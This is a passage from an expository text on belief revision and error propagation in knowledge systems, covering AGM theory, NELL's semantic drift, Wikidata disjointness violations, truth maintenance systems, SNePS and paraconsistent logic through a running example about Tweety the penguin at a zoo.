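Switching to probabilities doesn't solve the problem of repeated revision. Under Bayes' rule, a program that has learned "Tweety does not fly" gives that sentence a probability of 1 and its denial a probability of 0. If a later report says that Tweety flies, updating on it would require dividing by zero. AGM at least allows a program to give up a belief it was completely certain of.

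### Beliefs without their reasons

Suppose an object looks red to you, and you conclude that it is red. You then learn that it is under red lights, which make other things look red too. This doesn't contradict your belief, because red things also look red under red light. Vacuity therefore requires you to add the new information and keep believing that the object is red, even though you no longer have a good reason to believe it.

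Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, use cases like this to argue that a set of beliefs doesn't contain enough information to determine how it should change. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. The red lights are an undercutting defeater. At the zoo, the keeper might discover that a careless colleague entered "bird" for every new arrival. This would remove the reason for believing "Tweety is a bird" without contradicting it.

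Even a conclusion that you don't accept can affect what you should believe later. Suppose Smith and Jones seem equally reliable, and each tells you that the other is a liar. You should not believe either of them. If Smith then says that it is raining, you shouldn't believe that either, because you still have an unresolved reason to think he is a liar. Your belief set contains neither "Smith is a liar" nor its denial, so it doesn't show that you have this reason.

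Pollock and Gillies propose replacing the belief set with a graph that records which perceptions and conclusions support or defeat which others. A program revises the graph by adding a whole argument rather than a sentence, then working out which conclusions survive. On their account, almost all the AGM postulates fail. The Success postulate fails, for example, when you see pink elephants but know that you are hallucinating. The Levi identity also fails, because the program can't always determine which old beliefs to remove until it has compared the strength of the new argument with that of the old ones.

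The objection to success partly depends on what counts as new information. Pollock and Gillies start with a perception, which you may decide to distrust, while AGM starts with a sentence you have already accepted. The red lights example is a bigger problem for AGM. An entrenchment ranking can reflect how good the reasons for a belief are, but vacuity applies whatever the ranking.

Gärdenfors defends a coherence view, on which what matters most is how well a belief fits with the others, and its origin need not matter. He reports Jon Doyle's reply that this view differs less than it seems to from one that keeps track of reasons, and that keeping track of reasons is the most direct way to implement the coherence view on a computer. Programs can store each conclusion with the beliefs it came from. However, Pollock and Gillies's theory is also idealised. It defines the revised beliefs as those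 that would survive all possible reasoning, which they acknowledge no agent ever finishes.

### How hard revision is to compute

Even with a ranking, a program may take a very long time to work out what follows from its revised beliefs. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a situation where *a* is true and *q* is false proves that *q* does not follow from *a*. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and every known method for solving one takes exponentially long in the worst case.

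But ordinary logic is already this hard. If the zoo starts with no beliefs and learns *a*, its revised beliefs are the consequences of *a*. Gärdenfors, summarising work by Bernhard Nebel, notes that even this trivial case is co-NP-complete. Nebel also found that the methods he studied for revising belief bases were no harder than ordinary logic if they satisfied all the AGM postulates. The survey's description is about right for those methods.

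A ranking can reduce the computation needed because the program doesn't have to search through combinations of entries. The zoo's program can use ordinary logical queries to check whether the entries of rank 3 imply "Tweety flies", then whether those of rank 2 and above do, and so on until the answer is yes.

Other methods are harder to compute, and *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1992) analyses several of them. One uses no ranking. It considers every group of old entries that is consistent with the new information and would become inconsistent with it if any other old entry were added. It then accepts only what follows from every one of these groups combined with the new information. If the new information means that the program can keep either entry, but not both, from each of 30 unrelated pairs, there are 2³⁰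 groups to consider, which is more than a billion.

For this method, they showed that deciding whether a sentence follows is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is harder than co-NP unless a widely held conjecture is false. A single situation no longer gives a quick proof that the sentence does not follow, because the program must also check that the group of entries true in that situation is as large as possible, which is itself a hard problem. "Generally co-NP-complete" therefore understates the difficulty of some well-known methods.

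A program might also need to answer hypothetical questions about what it would believe after a series of reports. In *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, Eiter and Gottlob (1993) found that these questions are Π₂ᵖ-complete too. They become PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder, if the nested questions can contain negations. All of these are worst-case results for propositional logic, so they don't rule out quick answers for a zoo knowledge base with a few dozen entries.

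### Revision and the missing category

Even a perfect ranking of beliefs and unlimited computing time would not give the zoo a category for penguins. Under the Levi identity, the revised beliefs are the consequences of the new sentence and the old beliefs that are kept. Neither the new sentence nor the old beliefs distinguish penguins from other birds, so the revised beliefs don't either.

Suppose the zoo makes the best available choice and deletes "every bird flies". Its remaining entries are all true. Then a second penguin, Pip, arrives on the same day as a new robin, and someone enters that both are birds. The program, which was brittle before the revision, is now incomplete, because it cannot determine whether either bird needs a roof.

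If the zoo had kept the weaker rule that every bird except Tweety flies, the robin would get its roof, but so would Pip.

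## How one wrong belief spreads

An error can spread through derivation, contradiction, mistaken repair or learning. While the zoo's knowledge base contained the false rule "every bird flies", the program may have ordered unnecessary roofs, deleted correct entries or learned from its own wrong answers. Deleting the rule may not undo these effects.

### Four routes

The simplest way for a wrong belief to spread is by derivation. The program concludes from the false rule that Tweety flies, and from this that he needs a roof. If it also plans the zoo's budget, it will add the price of the roof. Every conclusion that depends on the rule lacks support too, but some may still be true. The rule gives the right answer about Rob, who does fly. In a zoo with 99 robins and one penguin, it would be right about every bird but one, and people would have little reason to doubt it.

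A contradiction can do much more damage. In classical logic, the argument that turned Rob into a fish works for any sentence, and its general form takes three lines. Let *p* be "Tweety flies" and let *q* be any sentence at all, and suppose the knowledge base contains both *p* and ¬*p*:

1. *p*, which the knowledge base contains.
2. *p* or *q*, which follows from line 1 whatever *q* is.
3. *q*, which follows from line 2 and ¬*p*.

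Logicians call this explosion. People use the step to line 3 all the time. If your keys are in the car or the kitchen, and they aren't in the car, you look in the kitchen. The step goes wrong here because it relies on *p* being false, but the only support for line 2 was *p*. The conclusion need not be related to the original error, so a contradiction about what Tweety ate lets you derive as much as a contradiction about all birds. Some logics block one of these steps.

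A program that detects the contradiction may still repair it badly. Suppose the zoo's program keeps "every bird flies" and drops "Tweety is a bird". If another rule says that the vet checks every bird for avian flu, Tweety now misses his check. The knowledge base is consistent again, so nothing in it indicates a problem. If nine more penguins arrive and the program treats them the same way, it will have dropped ten true beliefs, and the knowledge base will contain no counterexamples to the false rule.

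A model that learns an error from a knowledge base can keep making it after the knowledge base is corrected. Suppose the zoo trains an image classifier to predict from a photograph whether a bird flies, using labels from its own knowledge base. Tweety's photograph is labelled "flies", so the classifier may learn that upright black-and-white birds fly, and apply this to Pip, the second penguin. If the zoo then deletes "every bird flies" from the knowledge base, the classifier can still wrongly predict that Pip flies, because deleting the rule doesn't change what the classifier learned.

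### How NELL learned from its own beliefs

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) is a well-documented case of errors spreading through learning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010. It built a knowledge base by reading web pages, then used that knowledge base to get better at reading. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version, which started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each came with 10 to 15 examples, and NELL had to find more.

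The slides *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) show how this kind of learning can drift. Given Paris, Pittsburgh and Seattle as examples of cities, a program finds phrases that contain them, such as "mayor of X" and "live in X". It then uses these phrases to look for more cities. "Live in X" leads to San Francisco, but also to "denial". With "denial" on its list of cities, the program picks up the phrase "traits such as X", which adds "anxiety" and "selfishness" to the list.

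To limit this drift, the researchers gave NELL four components that found evidence in different ways. One learned phrases like "mayor of X", and another took names from lists and tables on web pages. A third used the form of a name, such as whether it ended in "peak". The last learned rules, for example that an athlete plays in the same league as his team. People approved or rejected these rules, but otherwise NELL ran with very little human help.

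The components proposed candidate facts, and a separate module promoted the best ones to beliefs. It promoted a candidate if one component gave it a confidence above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower confidence. The phrase component calculated its confidence as

1 − 0.5ᶜ,

where *c* is the number of learned phrases that pointed to the candidate. Three phrases give 0.875 and four give about 0.94, so four phrases were enough to create a belief without any other evidence. After each round, the components trained again on the enlarged set of beliefs.

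NELL also had constraints on which categories could overlap, so that nothing could be both an athlete and a city, for example. Once NELL had accepted that a name belonged to one category, it would not promote the name to an incompatible one. This prevented many errors, but this version never demoted a belief. If it promoted a name to the wrong category first, it would keep that false belief and continue to reject the true one, as in mistaken repair.

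### Falling precision

In 67 days, NELL completed 66 rounds and promoted 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three equal periods and judged 100 randomly chosen new beliefs from each to estimate precision, the share of beliefs that are correct.

| Rounds | Newly promoted beliefs | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

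These estimates imply that NELL had about 64,000 false beliefs by the end, half of them from the last period. With samples of 100, each estimate could easily be off by several percentage points, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a fall from 90% to 57%.

Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the fall in precision. NELL's mistakes led to more mistakes, and it also found the easiest facts first, so it later needed more accurate methods to maintain the same precision. They did not measure how much each contributed. To find out, one could restart NELL twice from the middle of the run, once with its false beliefs and once without them, and compare what it learned next.

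The fall also varied widely between categories. In samples of 25 beliefs per period, NELL's record labels were 100% correct in every period and its vertebrates never fell below 96%. Its card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero, as NELL accepted strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games. Carlson and colleagues attribute these errors to web spam, so bad source material was also part of the problem.

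### The cookie mistake

The researchers traced one of NELL's mistakes step by step. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. But cookies are also small files that websites store on people's computers, and pages about browsers explain where these "are enabled". NELL therefore learned "X are enabled in" as a phrase that identifies baked goods. It then used the phrase to find "persistent cookies", a type of browser file. The component that examined the form of names also gave "persistent cookies" a high probability of being a baked good, because the name ends in "cookies", and NELL promoted it to that category.

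The belief that started this, that cookies are baked goods, was correct. But NELL's knowledge base stored strings of text rather than the things they referred to, so it had one entry for both baked cookies and browser cookies. The browser cookie was an unmodelled case, as Tweety was at the zoo. Someone checking the existing list of baked goods would have seen "cookies" on it and found no error.

Requiring agreement between components is a good defence if their errors are independent. If two components are each wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But in this case both components relied on the word "cookies", so the second one added very little evidence.

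Carnegie Mellon University's account of the project, *NELL*, reports that NELL also labelled "internet cookies" as baked goods, which set off "a domino effect of mistakes in that category". The researchers found this kind of error when they noticed that a few categories were less accurate than the others. They then began spending a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct.

The category of emotions had drifted in a similar way. NELL's earliest entries included shame, guilt and regret. By round 100 it had 2,636 supposed emotions, and the latest included "policy relevance", "practical assistance" and "full support". One of the phrases it had learned to use for finding emotions was "other countries have expressed X", which matches "full support" as well as "regret".

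According to the 2010 slides, 45 of NELL's 182 categories and relations needed major correction. The quick remedy was to delete everything NELL had extracted for these 45 after a chosen round and to label some negative examples. This also deletes any true beliefs from the later rounds, but it is much faster than judging thousands of entries one by one. The other three-quarters needed little or no correction, with an estimated precision of at least 90%.

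### What later versions of NELL changed

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL could by then delete beliefs after its confidence in them fell. Most of its constraints were soft, so it could violate one, with a penalty, if the evidence was strong enough. When a belief changed, NELL reconsidered only the beliefs directly connected to it in that round, but the effects could spread further in later rounds. People identified 85,088 incorrect beliefs during the first 802 rounds.

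In July 2017, NELL had about 117 million beliefs, only 3.81 million of them with high confidence. The accuracy of its most confident predictions improved between 2010 and 2016 on a test of 31 categories and relations. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because the researchers had also added new components and more web pages.

Some errors still survived, such as NELL's strong belief that phrases ending in "layer" were positions in a sports team, which led it to include "cloud layer" alongside "quarterback". Mitchell and colleagues write that it had no easy way to discover that most such phrases are not sports positions. They also point out that a program like NELL can check whether its beliefs are consistent with each other and with what it reads, but cannot directly check whether they are correct. A wrong belief will be consistent with what the program reads if the program misreads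 the web in the same way.

Agreement can nevertheless provide a good estimate of accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)².

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, then *r* must be 90%, assuming that the classifiers do better than chance. This calculation doesn't require any correct answers to compare against. But if all three classifiers always make the same mistakes, they will agree 100% of the time, and the formula will put their accuracy at 100% however low it really is. Mitchell and colleagues describe more flexible methods that allow for some dependence between errors. In tests on 15 of NELL's categories, the estimates were within one percentage point of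 the true accuracy on average. NELL did not yet use these methods.

### Wikidata's impossible classes

Derivation spreads errors on a very large scale in Wikidata, a public knowledge base that anyone can edit. It had over 113 million entries in August 2024. Editors arrange its classes in a hierarchy, so everything in a subclass also belongs to the classes above it. A single wrong link can therefore misplace every class and individual thing below it.

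Editors can also declare two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, used these declarations to look for errors. Of Wikidata's 7,027 disjoint pairs, 51 had subclass violations, where some class was under both members of the pair, directly or through other classes. Adding up the results for each pair gives 86,042 subclass violations and 9,951,333 instance violations, where an individual thing belonged to both classes.

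These totals can count the same item more than once. The class "Turkmen tribes", for example, counts twice because it violates two disjoint pairs. It falls under both "abstract entity" and "concrete object", and under both "person" and "organization". Some violations may also arise because the declaration of disjointness is wrong, not because an item is misplaced. Wikidata declared land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft disjoint, although a seaplane is both an aircraft and a watercraft. But the totals also leave out every wrong link that doesn't put something in two disjoint classes.

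To reduce the list to a manageable size, Doğan and Patel-Schneider look for "culprits". A class is a culprit if it falls under both members of a disjoint pair but none of the classes directly above it does. "Bow" is one, because it falls under both "gun" and "draft weapon". Its 26 subclasses all inherit the problem, and fixing "bow" will probably fix them too. A culprit here is a single class, not a culprit set. An editor who finds "bow" knows where to look but still has to choose which statement to remove.

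Doğan and Patel-Schneider found 14,480 culprits, each of which accounts on average for about six subclass violations and 687 instance violations. The distribution is very uneven. All but 960 of the culprits involve a single pair, "abstract entity" and "concrete object", and most of these come from one mistake about genes.

The word "gene" can mean a sequence of bases, which is information, or a physical molecule in an organism. Wikidata had a single class for both meanings and placed it under "abstract entity". Editors had also placed more than 10,600 particular kinds of gene under "concrete object", so each of these came under both classes and was a culprit. "Gene" itself was not a culprit because it came under only "abstract entity". The method therefore identified the classes just below the mistake but not "gene", where the mistake was. Someone had to notice that the culprits had "gene"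 in common. Doğan and Patel-Schneider calculate that at most 3,728 mistakes account for all 14,480 culprits.

Another of their examples is very similar to the zoo's rule about birds. Wikidata placed "lake" under "natural object", which implied that every lake is natural. It also placed a class for artificial lakes under both "lake" and "artificial object". One possible repair is to create a class for natural lakes and move the link to "natural object" there, just as the zoo could restrict its rule to birds that fly.

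Wikidata remains useful despite its contradictions because it stores disjointness declarations as ordinary statements and draws no conclusions from them. Separate programs look for violations and report them to editors. A classical reasoner that treated every declaration as an axiom could start the three-line proof of explosion from any of the millions of instance violations. A subclass violation alone would be less serious, since it implies only that the class has no members.

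### Repairs to Wikidata

Before their August count, Doğan and Patel-Schneider had repaired the class "biological sequence", which had the same ambiguity as "gene" and caused around 50,000 subclass violations. They kept it under "abstract entity", removed its link to the physical side, and cited another database in support. For "gene", they proposed keeping the physical meaning and removing the abstract one. Both choices remove violations, so consistency alone can't determine which meaning a class should have.

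They had not made the change to "gene" when they published, to avoid interfering with the rest of their investigation. They had dealt with most of the disjoint pairs that caused only a few violations and left those with more for later. *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology* (Patel-Schneider, October 2025) still listed disjointness violations among the problems that make Wikidata's classes less reliable.

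Other researchers have looked for changes that fix many violations at once. Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, studied repairs that alter the hierarchy or the constraints instead of individual facts. *WiCleanData* (2026) automates some of this work. In one example, it resolves a violation of the constraint on which things can have a "notable work" by replacing the classes "human" and "animal actor" with the broader class "individual animal". But relaxing a constraint removes the warning whether or not the fact was wrong. If an editor now gives a racehorse a notable work by mistake, the new constraint will allow it.

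### What determines how far an error reaches

A general belief can affect more conclusions than a specific one. A wrong link on "bow" affects 26 subclasses, while the one on "gene" created more than 10,000 culprits. An error at the top of Wikidata's hierarchy could affect even more classes, since "abstract entity" has more than 1.3 million subclasses and "concrete object" has nearly 2.8 million.

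A belief's generality matters only if the system draws conclusions from that belief. "Every bird flies" covers every bird, but a program for a zoo with two birds draws only a few conclusions from it. A specific fact can have a much greater effect. If the same program has the wrong date for today, it will miscalculate every animal's age and schedule every dose of medicine for the wrong day.

The error also spreads further if nothing independent can contradict it. The mistake about "gene" was discovered because editors had placed particular genes under "concrete object" without following the link above them. The more classes a mistake like this affects, the more chances there are for someone's separate work to conflict with it. NELL had less protection because it used its existing beliefs to choose what to learn next, so each new "cookie" made the category of baked goods look better supported.

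A keeper can discover that Tweety doesn't fly by watching him. But an image classifier trained on the zoo's labels will probably report that he does, and treating its output as independent evidence would make the program more confident in the original mistake.

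## Tracing a wrong belief and limiting the damage

Deleting "every bird flies" from the zoo's knowledge base doesn't cancel the roof the zoo has already planned for Tweety, a penguin. To find that plan, the program needs a record of which beliefs led to it. In 1979, six years before the AGM theory, Jon Doyle published a design for keeping such records, which he called a truth maintenance system. Despite its name, the system only tracks what the program has reason to believe and can't check whether any of it is true. Almeida and Casals suspect that systems from this period still contain useful lessons, because their designers had to make them run quickly and handle information as it arrived.

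### Doyle's "in" and "out" labels

A truth maintenance system works alongside a program that draws conclusions. Each time the program draws one, the system stores a justification, which is a list of the beliefs the conclusion came from. In Doyle's version, which de Kleer (1986) summarises in *An Assumption-based TMS*, a belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise. A simple justification is valid if every belief on its list is in. "Out" means only that the program has no current reason for the belief, so "Tweety flies" can be out without "Tweety does not fly" being in.

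The zoo's entries need no support from other beliefs, so they start as in. The system also stores two justifications about Tweety:

- "Tweety flies" comes from "Tweety is a bird" and "every bird flies".
- "Tweety needs a roof" comes from "Tweety flies" and "whatever flies needs a roofed enclosure".

Now someone withdraws "every bird flies", and that belief goes out. The only justification for "Tweety flies" contains it, so "Tweety flies" goes out too. "Tweety needs a roof" goes out for the same reason. "Tweety is a bird" stays in because it never depended on the rule.

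Suppose the zoo had also recorded that predators live near Tweety's enclosure and that any enclosure near predators needs a roof. "Tweety needs a roof" would then have a second justification that is still valid, so the belief would stay in.

The system keeps beliefs that are out, along with their justifications, so it doesn't have to derive them again. If someone puts the rule back, "Tweety flies" and the need for a roof come back in.

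A system must not keep two beliefs whose only support is each other. Suppose the budget includes a roof because Tweety needs one, and a clerk has recorded the budget item as a reason to believe that Tweety needs a roof. When the system stops believing "Tweety flies", these two beliefs could still support each other. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring each belief to have a chain of support that doesn't loop back on itself.

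### How Doyle's system handles a contradiction

A justification can also list beliefs that must be out, which lets the system represent a default rule. For example, "Tweety flies" could depend on "Tweety is a bird" being in and "Tweety is an exception" being out. De Kleer's summary uses "assumption" for a belief that currently depends on another belief being out.

When the keeper reports that Tweety does not fly, the system follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumption "Tweety flies". It then creates a justification for "Tweety is an exception". Because it now accepts that belief, it retracts "Tweety flies" and the conclusion that depended on it, that a roof is needed.

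This method is called dependency-directed backtracking. A simpler program would undo its most recent choice, whether or not that choice contributed to the contradiction. De Kleer gives a small puzzle with three yes-or-no choices, where trying every combination takes 24 demanding calculations and undoing the latest choice takes 14. He counts eight of those 14 as easily avoidable, most of them by tracking dependencies.

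The records show which assumptions led to a contradiction, but not which of them is false. If there are several, the system picks one to give up. If the zoo entered "every bird flies" as a strict rule, the search finds no assumption to give up, and a person has to choose what to change.

De Kleer, who was arguing for his own alternative, lists several other drawbacks of Doyle's system. It works with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so if two beliefs conflict, it has to drop one, even though conclusions that depend on just one of them might still be useful. Temporarily changing an assumption to see what would follow is also difficult, because the only direct way is to introduce a contradiction, which then can't be removed.

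Finding a set of labels that satisfies every justification can take a long time, and a belief may switch between in and out many times before the search ends. Sometimes no such set exists. Suppose the zoo adds the rule "put Tweety on the list for a roof unless he is on the list". If he is off the list, the rule puts him on, but once he is on, the rule no longer justifies keeping him there. A program that doesn't check for such loops would add and remove him forever.

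### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

De Kleer's programs for finding faults in electronic circuits had to compare conflicting assumptions about which components were working. His 1986 design therefore replaces "in" and "out" with a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions that support a conclusion.

Suppose the zoo treats these five entries as assumptions:

- *T*: Tweety is a bird.
- *R*: Rob is a bird.
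- *F*: Every bird flies.
- *E*: Whatever flies needs a roofed enclosure.
- *P*: Predators live near Tweety's enclosure.

It also takes as certain that an enclosure near predators needs a roof. "Tweety flies" follows from *T* and *F*, so its label is {*T*, *F*}. "Tweety needs a roof" has two supporting sets, {*T*, *F*, *E*} and {*P*}.

If the zoo treats the keeper's report as certain too, *T* and *F* can't both be true. The system records {*T*, *F*} as inconsistent and removes every set that contains both from every label.

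| Conclusion | Label before the report | Label after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety flies | {*T*, *F*} | empty |
| Tweety needs a roof | {*T*, *F*, *E*}, {*P*} | {*P*} |
| Rob flies | {*R*, *F*} | {*R*, *F*} |
| Rob needs a roof | {*R*, *F*, *E*} | {*R*, *F*, *E*} |

There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose from the five assumptions, and the 24 that don't include both *T* and *F* remain usable. For example, the program can assume *R*, *F*, *E* and *P*, and derive that Rob needs a roof. Or it can assume *T*, *R*, *E* and *P*, and derive that Tweety is a bird, but then it can't determine whether Rob flies. It doesn't have to choose between these two sets of assumptions. If the keeper might be wrong, the zoo can make his report a sixth assumption, *K*. The inconsistent combination is then {*T*, *F*, *K*}, and the program can still use any two of the three together.

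When a conclusion comes from several beliefs, the system takes one set from each of their labels and merges them, for every possible choice. It then discards any merged set that contains an inconsistent combination or another of the merged sets. In de Kleer's example, one belief has the label {*A*, *B*}, {*B*, *C*, *D*} and the other has {*A*, *C*}, {*D*, *E*}. Merging gives four sets:

{*A*, *B*, *C*}, {*A*, *B*, *D*, *E*}, {*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*} and {*B*, *C*, *D*, *E*}.

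If {*A*, *B*, *E*} is inconsistent, the second set must be removed. The third is redundant because it contains the first. The new label is therefore {*A*, *B*, *C*}, {*B*, *C*, *D*, *E*}.

This makes it easy to switch between sets of assumptions. A conclusion holds under a consistent set of assumptions exactly when that set includes every assumption in at least one of the sets in the conclusion's label. The clerk's circular reasoning about the budget also causes no trouble, because two beliefs that support only each other have empty labels.

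The main difficulty is the number of possible sets, which doubles with each new assumption. De Kleer still considers the design practical with 1,000 assumptions, because the system stores only the smallest sets and one small inconsistent combination can eliminate a huge number of others. But a label can still become very long. Suppose two keepers independently report that each of 20 birds is indoors, and the zoo treats every report as an assumption. "All the birds are indoors" then has 2²⁰ smallest supporting sets, more than a million, because either keeper's report is enough for each bird.

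Deleting a justification also takes a lot of computation. If it helped to establish an inconsistent combination of assumptions, the system may have to restore larger combinations that it had discarded as redundant, and possibly recheck every label. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that might turn out to be wrong, and declaring that assumption inconsistent if it does. This works only if the designer anticipates the error. He also says that his design suits problems where the program needs to find all the solutions, and that Doyle's is better for finding one.

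### Whether a belief needs its reasons

Doyle's and de Kleer's systems keep a conclusion only while its recorded reasons hold, which is the foundations approach to belief revision. On the coherence approach, a belief can stay as long as it fits with the others and there is no special reason to doubt it. Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence approach, and Doyle replied to them in 1992.

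Under Harman's "principle of conservatism", one is justified in continuing to accept something unless there is a special reason not to. When the zoo gives up "every bird flies", this principle lets a program keep "Rob flies", as AGM contraction can. But the keeper's report doesn't contradict "Tweety needs a roof" either, so the program could keep that too.

Harman thought that people should abandon a belief if they realise their reasons for it are bad. His disagreement with the foundations approach is therefore mostly about beliefs whose reasons people have forgotten. He and Gärdenfors point out that people rarely keep track of their reasons, and often keep a belief after its original basis no longer holds. Doyle answers that a program doesn't have to reason like a person, as long as its method is feasible and produces useful results.

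Gärdenfors also objects that recording every derivation and using the records to revise beliefs takes too much work. Doyle replies that coherence theories use all the logical consequences of a set of beliefs, which takes far more work than recording a finite number of derivations. He adds that an entrenchment ranking has to cover every sentence in the language. Mary-Anne Williams later weakened this second point by proving that a ranking of a finite list of assumptions determines a ranking of all the other sentences.

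Gärdenfors suggests that a program could recover the reasons for a belief from its entrenchment ranking. Doyle's counterexample is a belief with two independent reasons of equal rank. Suppose the zoo gives its lowest rank to both "every bird flies" and "predators live near Tweety's enclosure". Under the simple test for revision, the program keeps only the old beliefs that rank above the one the report contradicts. It discards the belief about predators along with the rule, and so has no reason left to build a roof, even though Tweety needs one. A truth maintenance system would have kept the belief about predators, since the report is unrelated to it.

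Doyle has the better argument for a program that needs to undo the effects of an error. The coherence approach can keep more true beliefs, such as "Rob flies", but it has no record that would let the program tell them apart from false beliefs that came from the same rule.

### SNePS and its list of suspects

SNePS, developed at the State University of New York at Buffalo, is a working reasoning system that uses records like de Kleer's. Johnson and Shapiro (2000), in *Implementing Integrity Constraints in an Existing Belief Revision System*, describe how it handles contradictions. Each belief has one or more "origin sets", each containing user entries that the belief came from. When two beliefs contradict each other, SNePS merges an origin set of one with an origin set of the other and shows the merged set to the user, who chooses an entry to remove. If there are several merged sets, the user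 has to remove at least one entry from each.

Johnson and Shapiro added recommendations and an automatic mode for when the recommendations point to a single entry. The program makes three lists of suspect entries: those the user considers least credible, those that appear in the most inconsistent sets, and those that support the fewest other beliefs. It then looks for the smallest group of entries that the lists have in common, or uses the shortest list if they don't overlap. In a tie, it gives priority to credibility.

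In the zoo example, the beliefs that might be wrong are "Tweety is a bird", "every bird flies" and the keeper's report. If the user has ranked the rule about birds as the least credible, the program correctly removes it. If all three are equally credible, the automatic mode removes the one that supports the fewest other beliefs. This always puts new information at a disadvantage, and here it would remove the keeper's report, which has only just arrived and has nothing depending on it yet.

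Johnson and Shapiro (1999), in *Finding and Resolving Contradictions in a Battle Scenario*, tested the automatic mode on a fictional battle in France in 1940. The program advised a French general who believed the Germans in the area had no tanks, because the unit he thought was their main one had none. When German tanks attacked, the program removed the entry identifying that unit as the main one, since it was the least credible entry behind the contradiction. A surprise advance then contradicted the belief that a nearby French division was strong. Three entries tied for least credible, and the program removed the one about the division because it supported the fewest other beliefs. The program had concluded before the attack that the French had an advantage, but afterwards it could no longer derive an advantage for either side.

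Johnson and Shapiro wrote the rules and simplified the story themselves, so the demonstration shows that the method works as designed but doesn't measure how often it chooses correctly. They remark that people have trouble correcting their inferences after giving up an underlying belief, and that such mistakes can be extremely harmful in battle. Harman and Gärdenfors cite the same habit in favour of coherence, but here it is a reason to have a program make the corrections.

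SNePS can also contain a contradiction without detecting it. It detects the contradiction at once if its beliefs include both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly". But if they include only "Tweety is a bird", "every bird flies" and "Tweety does not fly", it detects the contradiction only when it derives "Tweety flies", for example to answer a question. Johnson and Shapiro point out that no practical system can derive everything in advance, so its knowledge base can at best be "not known to be inconsistent".

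### Working around a contradiction

A user of SNePS may also choose to leave a contradiction in place. This is safe because SNePS uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other sentence. The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic of this kind in 1977 for computers that receive information from several sources. In Belnap's logic, a sentence has one of four values, depending on what the computer has been told: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither.

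The rules for combining sentences are straightforward:

- "Not *p*" counts as told true if *p* was told false, and as told false if *p* was told true.
- "*p* or *q*" counts as told true if at least one part was told true, and as told false only if both parts were told false.

The zoo's program has been told both that Tweety flies (*p*) and that Tweety does not fly. It has been told nothing about whether Rob is a fish (*q*). "*p* or *q*" counts as told true because *p* does, and "not *p*" counts as told true because *p* was also told false. In classical logic, these two sentences imply *q*, which is how the program derived "Rob is a fish" from a contradiction about Tweety. In Belnap's logic, the inference is invalid because both premises were told true but *q* was not.

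The drawback is that the same inference is no longer valid anywhere, even in ordinary cases such as looking for your keys in the kitchen because they aren't in the car. The zoo's rule has the same problem if it is written as "Rob is not a bird or Rob flies". Belnap avoided this by treating a rule as an instruction to add information, so when the program is told "Rob is a bird", it marks "Rob flies" as told true.

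With rules like this, an error can still spread through derivation. "Tweety flies" is marked as both told true and told false, so the enclosure rule applies and marks "Tweety needs a roof" as told true. Nothing marks that conclusion as told false, so it looks like an undisputed fact. De Kleer's system would have removed it unless it had other support.

Cyc separates conflicting entries into different contexts instead. To answer a question asked in one context, it can use only the entries there and in the more general contexts above it. The zoo could have one context for the aviary, where every bird flies, and another for the penguin pool, where none does. The two rules contradict each other only if the program applies both to the same bird.

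Dividing a knowledge base into contexts requires someone to know where to draw the boundaries, and the zoo had no reason to create a context for penguins before Tweety arrived. The program also cannot combine facts from separate contexts unless an engineer connects them. If the engineers put a false rule in a general context, every context below it inherits the mistake.

Database researchers have a third method, which Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki introduced in 1999. It uses repairs, which are consistent versions of the database that differ from the original as little as possible. The program gives only the answers that hold in every repair, so it doesn't have to choose one.

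The usual version of this method treats rules as correct and changes only facts. Suppose the zoo's program has the rule "birds fly" and the facts "Tweety is a bird", "Tweety does not fly" and "Rob is a bird". One repair drops "Tweety is a bird", and another drops "Tweety does not fly". Rob flies under both repairs, so the program gives him a roof. The repairs disagree about whether Tweety flies, so the program gives no answer. This limits the damage well, but the method can't correct the rule if the rule is false.

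If the program may also drop "every bird flies", there is a third repair, in which nothing implies that Rob flies. It then no longer follows from every repair that he flies, so the program can't recommend a roof for him. The program can recommend the roof only if it isn't allowed to drop "every bird flies", even though that rule is false.

The number of repairs can also grow exponentially. If each of 40 birds has two conflicting enclosure numbers, there are 2⁴⁰ repairs, about a trillion. A program can answer many simple questions without going through them all, but for others the problem is co-NP-complete, as it is for AGM revision. A faster alternative is to use only the facts that appear in every repair, but this loses some answers. For example, if Rob's entries place him in enclosures 3 and 4, both in the north wing, every repair puts him in the north wing. The faster method drops both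 entries, so it can't conclude that he is there.

### Errors that contradict nothing

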